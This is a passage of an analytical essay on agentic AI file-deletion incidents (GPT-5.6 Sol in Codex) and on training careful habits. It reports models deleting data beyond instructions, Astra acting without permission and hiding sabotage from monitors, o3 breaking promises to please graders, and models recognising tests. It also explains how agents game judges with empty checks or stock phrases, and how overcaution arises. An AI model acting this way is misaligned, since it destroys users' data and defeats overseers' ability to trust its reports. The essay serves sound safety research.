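Within days of the release, users began reporting losses much like those in the card. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Matt Shumer, the head of the AI company OthersideAI, said that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task, and the developer Joey Kudish said that it had deleted files it should not have touched.

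Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database. 鹭羽 reports that he had asked Sol for a small set of basic data to test an application on his own computer. Sol produced the data without trouble, but after running end-to-end tests, it began cleaning up data without being asked and deleted the production database. It could not restore a backup automatically, but Lemos had made one by hand an hour earlier.

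His account closely resembles the database example. Nobody has independently confirmed the details, so it is unclear whether Sol checked the connection and misread it or never checked it.

On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without its protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). In these cases, the model tried to change the HOME variable to define a temporary directory, then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the directory that HOME normally refers to.

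On Mac and Linux computers, HOME holds the path of the user's personal folder, where programs look for their settings. To run a program without disturbing those settings, someone can point HOME at an empty temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. The delete command may use the name HOME instead of the folder's actual path. If HOME has reverted to its original value by then, perhaps because the agent's next command runs in a new shell, the command deletes the user's real files. Sottiaux did not spell out the sequence, but this is one way it could happen.

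Printing the value of HOME before deleting takes almost no effort, and here it would have shown whether the command was about to remove a temporary folder or the user's entire home directory. In most sessions, though, the change to HOME works as intended and the check doesn't affect the result.

### Fixes in the software and in training

Sottiaux said OpenAI was updating the instructions Codex gives the model, steering users towards safer permission settings, and adding safeguards to the surrounding software. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that he also promised a full post-mortem within days.

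By August 20, OpenAI had made Codex verify the target of every deletion command before running it and had removed one way users could accidentally turn on full access, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Decoder. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME for temporary folders, improved automated checks on risky deletions, and added more safety training with reinforcement learning. The training claim is the least certain because it rests on that summary alone.

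With the target check, the software does the checking that a careful agent would otherwise do itself. In the earlier formula for expected disasters, N × hd × (1 − qe), this raises the checking rate q to 1 for every command it covers, while training can only bring q close to 1. Training still matters for deletions that a check on shell commands might miss, such as when an agent deletes files from within a program it has written or removes records through a database connection.

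### Why trained caution did not prevent the deletions

The trained habit may have been too narrow. OpenAI had rewarded models for leaving a simulated user's edits alone, and tested them mainly on that. Deleting a home folder through a misdirected variable, wiping a database after a test run and choosing substitute virtual machines are different mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results in long sessions also suggest that the protection did not extend far beyond the situations used in training. This explanation fits all three kinds of incident, although it better explains why the training did not prevent them than why the models issued each command.

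Sottiaux says the model slipped. This fits the HOME error, in which the model apparently tried to delete a temporary folder but named the wrong one. A competitor's model had a similar accident, which makes it less likely that one company's training recipe caused the error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that loss to a conflict between variables, after an automatic safety system had switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8. But a slip doesn't explain the deletion of the virtual machines, because Sol had registered that it hadn't found the ones it was asked to delete, and it deleted others instead.

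Grading conduct could have helped prevent the slip if Sol often deletes folders without first displaying their paths, but OpenAI has not reported how often Sol does this.

The agent's permissions made the damage possible. By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that limits file edits to the current project and blocks network access. Under those settings, the agent could not have deleted a home folder or reached a remote database. Vaughan writes that every reported deletion happened in full access mode with no sandbox, while Sottiaux says only that this was "most commonly" the case.

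Users had reason to give up this protection. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that when he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or allow all of them. Similar losses predate GPT-5.6. In a March 2026 forum thread titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user running GPT-5.4 reported deletions outside the project folder. Loose permissions help explain why a bad command did so much harm, but they don't explain why the model issued it or why reports became more frequent in July.

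Wider use could account for some of the increase. If a fault deletes files in one of every 100,000 full-access sessions, it will do so in ten of a million sessions and a hundred of ten million, with no change in the model. Publicity also adds to the number of reports, because a widely read post prompts others to describe their own losses. One article listed by the AI Incident Database says Shumer's post had 4.5 million views. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux called these incidents extremely rare, but calculating a rate requires the number of sessions as well as the number of accidents.

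Usage can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's own tests compared Sol with GPT-5.5 on similar tasks and found Sol more likely to exceed its instructions. The best-supported explanation combines this somewhat greater tendency with two other causes: Sol's training in caution covered only some kinds of destruction, and users ran it where nothing else would stop a mistake. This isn't strong evidence against grading careful habits, because OpenAI had not described any reward for checking a target before deleting it.

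### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went further in that direction with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which it trained to be careful with consequential actions. In adversarial tests set in simulated workplaces, the share of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0% without the confirmation policy. Since the model had no such policy to follow in these tests, it has probably acquired some caution of its own and is not only following instructions.

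Even with a measured rate of 0.0%, Astra's true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% if the test had 1,000 cases. If one real task in a thousand presents a similar danger, as in the database example, a failure rate of 2.9% would cause 29 destructive actions per million tasks, and a rate of up to 0.3% would cause at most three. This estimate assumes that a model acts the same way in a test as in real work, which may not be true if it can recognise the test.

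OpenAI also counted automated flags for severe misaligned behaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks. The flags fell from 73 to 34, or from about 13 to 6 per 10,000 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Tests on this scale can also detect fairly rare events. In the database example, an agent that never checked its target would cause about 11 disasters in 54,218 tasks.

The flags cover severe misaligned behaviour in general, not just deletions. If one flag in ten concerned deleted data, those cases would have fallen from about seven to three, which could easily be chance. Automated graders also make mistakes, which matter more when the behaviour is rare. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautions that its labels for ordinary ChatGPT conversations may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours. When it compared simulated rates with real ones for those conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2,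 with larger errors in the rarer categories.

Astra's results also cannot isolate the effect of process grading, because the model differed from earlier ones in capability, training data and safety training. A more capable model may make fewer destructive mistakes because it understands its situation better, and training on planted hazards with outcome rewards could produce the same figures as rewarding careful conduct. Developers could separate these causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding careful habits in only one, and testing both with identical instructions and permissions. Li and Shi did something like this with small models, but they measured rule violations rather than rare losses.

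Such a comparison would be expensive but feasible for a large developer. The developer would need to run each copy on about 15,000 simulated tasks to detect a fall like the one in Astra's flags at twice its standard error. If only a tenth of the flags concerned deletions, detecting a similar fall in those alone would take about 150,000 tasks per copy. Planting hazards in the test tasks would considerably reduce the number of tasks needed.

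Reports of serious accidents continued with the GPT-6 family. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user named lasertiger describes asking GPT-6 Sol, a different model from Astra, to reboot a Linux server. The user says the model destroyed several containers and systemd, the software that starts and manages the server's services, and that this cost more than $10,000. One unverified complaint can't show how often such accidents happen, but it describes another hazard that a test built around overwritten edits would not cover.

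### Recklessness in Claude

Anthropic found a related problem in its own models when it assessed several cybersecurity incidents. Claude repeatedly showed recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also showed a recurring bias in its reasoning, tending to dismiss or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards and considered these incidents more serious.

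The incident that concerned Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which made elaborate efforts to get a harmful package onto PyPI, the site where most Python programmers get shared code. This was more than a careless deletion, because the model worked persistently towards a harmful step. But the model also had a mistaken belief about its surroundings, which resembles the misdirected connection in the database example.

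Biased reasoning is a particular problem for rewards that count checks. Suppose an agent displays the name of the server before every deletion, sees that the server belongs to a customer, decides that the name must be part of a simulation, and goes ahead. A script that looks for the check would give full credit, even though the check didn't prevent the deletion.

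## How grading careful habits can fail

A bonus for checking can reward checks whose results the agent ignores. It can also fail if the judge makes mistakes, if the agent becomes too cautious, or if the agent is careful only when it expects to be graded.

### Empty checks

In the database example, the agent might keep displaying its target before 99% of deletions but stop using what it sees. If the protective effect then falls from 0.9 to 0.2, disasters rise from 22 to about 160 per million episodes, while the habit score stays at 99%.

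Training can push an agent towards empty checks, in which it displays the server's name without comparing it with the user's instructions. Suppose that displaying the name lowers the score by 0.004 and making the comparison lowers it by another 0.006. A script that detects only the display gives the agent 0.02 either way. Skipping the comparison therefore raises the score by 0.006 in every episode, while the extra disasters lower it by 0.7 × 0.0002 = 0.00014 on average. The gain is about 43 times the loss.

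An agent can also ask for permission and then act without getting it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, Astra had correctly identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A grader that counted requests for permission would still have given it credit. Clearer instructions made malicious actions much less common. Astra took them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

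The best way to detect empty checks is to plant hazards in test episodes and measure how many disasters the checks prevent. In 100 episodes with a planted live database, an agent with an empty check would cause about 16 disasters, compared with 2 for an agent with a real check. Without planted hazards, it would take about 100,000 episodes for the agent with the empty check to cause 16 disasters. A developer can also replay an episode and change only the name that the check displays. If the agent deletes just as often when the name belongs to a live system, the check is empty.

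A test can detect this problem but not fix it. The outcome reward would make the comparison worthwhile only if hazards appeared in more than 4.3% of training episodes. The developer could instead plant fewer hazards and give a separate reward for stopping when one appears.

### Errors that an agent can find

A model judge's mistakes reduce the effective bonus to b(t − f), the formula given earlier. If the judge recognises 90% of real checks and wrongly credits 10% of episodes without one, a bonus of 0.02 is effectively 0.016, which still exceeds the 0.01 that checking takes away. The net incentive to check falls from 0.0102 to 0.0062, and raising the bonus to 0.025 would restore it.

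This calculation assumes that the errors are random. Suppose instead that all the false credit comes from the phrase "target verified", which happens to appear in a tenth of the episodes without a check. An audit would find the same 10% error rate. But an agent that writes the phrase every time earns 0.019 per episode, after a deduction of 0.001 for writing it, compared with 0.008 for a real check. As the phrase spreads, the judge's false-credit rate rises towards 100%. A larger bonus would then make the problem worse.

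*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a real case from mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scored each step, and training added up the scores. Steps in which the model was thinking about the problem tended to score well, so the model learned to write only those steps and never solved anything. The paper's remedy is to replace the sum of the remaining step scores with their minimum:

min(rₜ, …, rₙ)

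Here rₜ is the score of the current step and rₙ is the score of the final step. Suppose an agent's record has nine harmless steps that each score 0.9 and one unchecked deletion that scores 0.1. The sum is 8.2, and five more harmless steps would raise it to 12.7. The minimum is 0.1 in both cases, so an agent can't raise it by adding harmless steps.

However, using the minimum score makes random grading errors more damaging. If the judge misses a tenth of real checks, an agent that checks all ten of its deletions gets a clean record only 35% of the time. The rule works best when the grader is a program that rarely makes mistakes.

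*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how a judge's traits can pass to the model it scores, also found in one experiment that summing the reward over tokens pushed the model towards short, typical outputs, averaging 29.5 characters late in training. Averaging the reward per token instead kept outputs near their original length, at 79.2 characters, and the model moved about a sixth as far from its starting point.

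An agent's description of its work can also mislead a judge. When OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a constraint, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described its own as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI notes that this need not be deliberate. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to hide a sabotage task from monitors. Astra once succeeded by presenting the change as a permitted test alongside genuine work, even though the monitor could see its reasoning and all its actions.

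Sometimes the grading criteria are unclear. In a test about obtaining consent, OpenAI found that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader whose answers were treated as correct. Some were about which file operation needed confirmation. In other cases, the monitor's uncertainty was over whether clicking "Compare" or saving a draft needed it. An agent trained on such a judge has an incentive to choose the interpretation that lets it act without asking the user.

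Developers can limit these problems by using programs to detect the agent's checks where possible, and by keeping a second judge out of training. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's don't, the agent has probably learned to exploit an error in the training judge. People should then read the highest-scoring records, where exploited errors are concentrated. A second judge built from the same model may make the same mistakes as the first, so developers still need tests with planted hazards.

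### What the judge should know

A judge that sees how an episode ended can spot consequences that don't appear in the command log. But the reason to hide the outcome is that nearly every unchecked deletion ends well, and a judge that sees a good outcome may excuse the missing check.

A judge that doesn't know the ending has to rely on foresight. *MONA* (2025) gives a formal version of the approval-based method described earlier. At each step, the agent learns to maximise only

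rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the episode. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later, so its foresight comes from the overseer.

The difference matters when an agent can make later bonuses easier to earn. Suppose that, early in a session, the agent writes a script that prints "target confirmed" before every deletion without checking the target. If training rewards the whole episode, the bonuses the agent later collects by using the script also reinforce the decision to write it. Under MONA, the only reward for writing the script is the overseer's approval at the time, and an overseer who reads the script can see that it confirms nothing.

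The agent could still run such a script if it already existed and its output fooled the overseer. *MONA* gives up some protection against single-step tricks in exchange for protection against plans spread over many steps, because single-step tricks are easier to address. The method also loses some of the benefit of outcome rewards, since an agent can no longer discover a long plan that works but that the overseer doesn't recognise as promising.

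A developer could apply the idea only to the habit bonus. The bonus would then reward just the check, while the outcome reward would still cover the whole episode. The agent could learn long plans for doing the work, but the bonus would not train it to plan for easy bonuses.

Outcomes are still useful for auditing the judge. If planted hazards cause disasters in episodes that the judge scored highly, the grading criteria need to change. If the judge also sees and grades the agent's reasoning, the agent can learn to write what graders like, which makes the reasoning less informative to anyone who later relies on it.

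### Too many questions

An agent rewarded for stopping to ask may ask all the time. Even a low rate of needless questions adds up over a long episode. If the agent has an independent probability f of stopping needlessly at each step, the chance of at least one needless stop in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰.

| Needless stops per step | Chance of at least one in 100 steps | Average number in 100 steps |
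|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 5 |
| 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.01 |

Overcaution can make an agent less safe as well as less useful. Suppose the rate of needless questions is 1%, one episode in a thousand contains a hazard, and the agent stops for 90% of hazards. In 1,000 episodes, users will see about 1,000 needless questions and 0.9 useful ones. Many will start approving requests without reading them. If a user reads only one in ten, the protective effect of a question falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and an agent that asks before 99% of deletions causes about 182 disasters per million episodes instead of 22. Other users will turn the questions off, as some Codex users did when they gave the agent full access to their computers.

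Asking can still be worth the user's time. On the earlier scale, where a wiped database counts as 10,000 hours of the user's time, a question before an unchecked deletion saves 1.8 hours on average. If each answer takes two minutes, the user could answer 54 questions before spending more time than that. One question before a deletion is clearly worthwhile, but asking at each of 100 steps would take 3.3 hours, and in a disposable sandbox even one question wastes the user's time.

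The reward for asking should apply only to steps that could destroy something, and the agent should first do whatever checks it can do alone. Training should also include tasks where the agent should go ahead without asking, with a small penalty for needless questions. Otherwise the agent can learn to ask about everything, much as agents that face only penalties can learn to do nothing.

Written grading criteria can reward a workable plan over simply declining to act. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes a training conversation in which a director wants the lights on warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness requires new firmware, and most of the 620 robots are busy. The criteria favor the lowest-risk plan that would work, such as updating a few charging robots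 near the tour route, and a flat refusal would score badly. The plan should also include clear conditions for stopping, a way to reverse the change and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

OpenAI's workplace tests suggest that explicit rules about asking for confirmation can be effective. With such rules in its instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%. Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, since it was already low.

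These figures measure only harm, so an agent that asked before every click could score just as well. A proper comparison would also report completed tasks and needless requests for confirmation, which OpenAI monitored when it tested GPT-5.4. Refusing harmless requests is a different kind of overcaution. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and also refused fewer harmless ones. This shows that making a model safer doesn't always make it more overcautious, but training may affect refusals and task interruptions differently.

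### Care or approval

Even if a developer has dealt with all of these problems, and the agent makes real checks and asks sensible questions, it may have learned either that deletions are dangerous or that graders like checks. An agent that learned one lesson would get the same reward in training as an agent that learned the other, so the developer can't use the reward to tell them apart. The two agents may behave differently once they think nobody is grading.

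Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model can behave as intended, but for the wrong reason. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but holds back because graders would probably notice.

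The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished at all costs. If each copy then does what its grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking. The conflict between grader and leaders matters because a model told only what the grader rewards might assume that everyone else wants it too.

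The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
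|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared for harmless choices of coding style. The models increasingly sided with the grader over users or company leaders, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports that the effect also appeared when the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports.

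These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released product. The documents also seem to have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often than before, perhaps because so many documents discussed honesty.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was a first attempt to repeat the result in another model. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with programmed rewards, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or on the amount and kind of training, and it is too early to treat it as an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

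The o3 run was aimed at capabilities, so this problem doesn't come from grading careful habits. An agent trained on test results can also become reward-seeking, and may then sacrifice care to pass the tests. Grading conduct gives such an agent a better target, but it might be careful only when it expects to be graded. Penalising lapses may not fix this, because the agent can learn which situations are graded while its underlying motive stays the same.

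### Which traits spread

Whether training produces care or approval-seeking depends partly on which one correlates with higher rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, the change is proportional to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively.

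Rewarding one trait can spread another that tends to occur with it. Suppose an agent checks in half its episodes, and writes "to be safe" in 80% of those and 20% of the others. The phrase then appears in 50% of episodes. If a bonus for checking raises the checking rate to 60% and nothing else changes, the phrase appears in 56%, even though the grader ignores it. A concern for what graders want could spread in the same way if it tended to occur with checking at the start.

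Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find which pressure makes a bad trait spread, so that developers can change that pressure. For careful habits, developers might use these measurements to see early in training whether the bonus was strengthening the agent's checks more than its reasoning about the grader.

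Developers need varied hazards to stop an agent from learning a few narrow tricks, but *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough diversity lets it dominate by the end. To see why, suppose that a developer plants ten kinds of hazard in equal numbers. A trick that satisfies the grader on one kind earns reward in only a tenth of the hazardous episodes. General care earns reward in all of them, and so does working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Variety therefore removes the narrow tricks but doesn't favor general care over reward-seeking.

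The most encouraging evidence that training can teach something general comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation on only the usual data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

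In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code, so it probably had not just memorised rules for particular situations. Training on good conduct in one field apparently changed its behaviour in others. A developer who rewards careful deletions would hope for the same effect.

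The results don't show whether the model learned to be careful or to seek approval, because a model that had become better at working out what graders want could also do well on a wide range of tests. In addition, the training graded replies in conversations, while the accidents discussed here come from commands. Developers could test for approval-seeking directly by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of an agent would learn that graders reward backups while users prefer speed, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies made backups equally often before risky deletions, their care would not depend on what graders reward.

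### Tests that a model recognises

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

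That difference alone is too small to explain the improvement. Suppose Astra was as risky as Sol whenever it didn't notice the test, and both models behaved perfectly whenever they noticed it. Sol received 73 flags, so Astra would have received about 68, but it received 34. For awareness to explain the whole fall, Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the tasks as tests. OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks in which neither mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags.

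However, a model can detect a test without mentioning it in writing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Astra also tends to write less reasoning than Sol, which leaves fewer chances to see whether it suspects a test.

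Recognition of being tested was far more common in environments designed to provoke misconduct. When Apollo Research examined Astra in six such environments, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. This limits what tests with planted hazards can show, because a model may realise it is being tested when a supposedly live database looks implausible.

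Suspecting a test can also make an agent look more careless than it would be in real use. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. An agent that deletes planted data because of this belief might be more careful with real data. But if it also mistakes a customer's system for a toy environment, it could delete data the customer needs.

Developers can rely less on tests if they also count careful habits in records of ordinary use, where users permit it. A thousand records from tests and a thousand from real work would be enough to detect a fall in the checking rate from 99% to 97%. If an agent checks less often in real work than in tests on similar tasks, its test results are too optimistic. If the rates match, the agent is less likely to be careful only when it thinks it is being tested, but an agent that seeks approval may expect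 monitoring in both places. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misalignment, so Astra would be correct to expect this.
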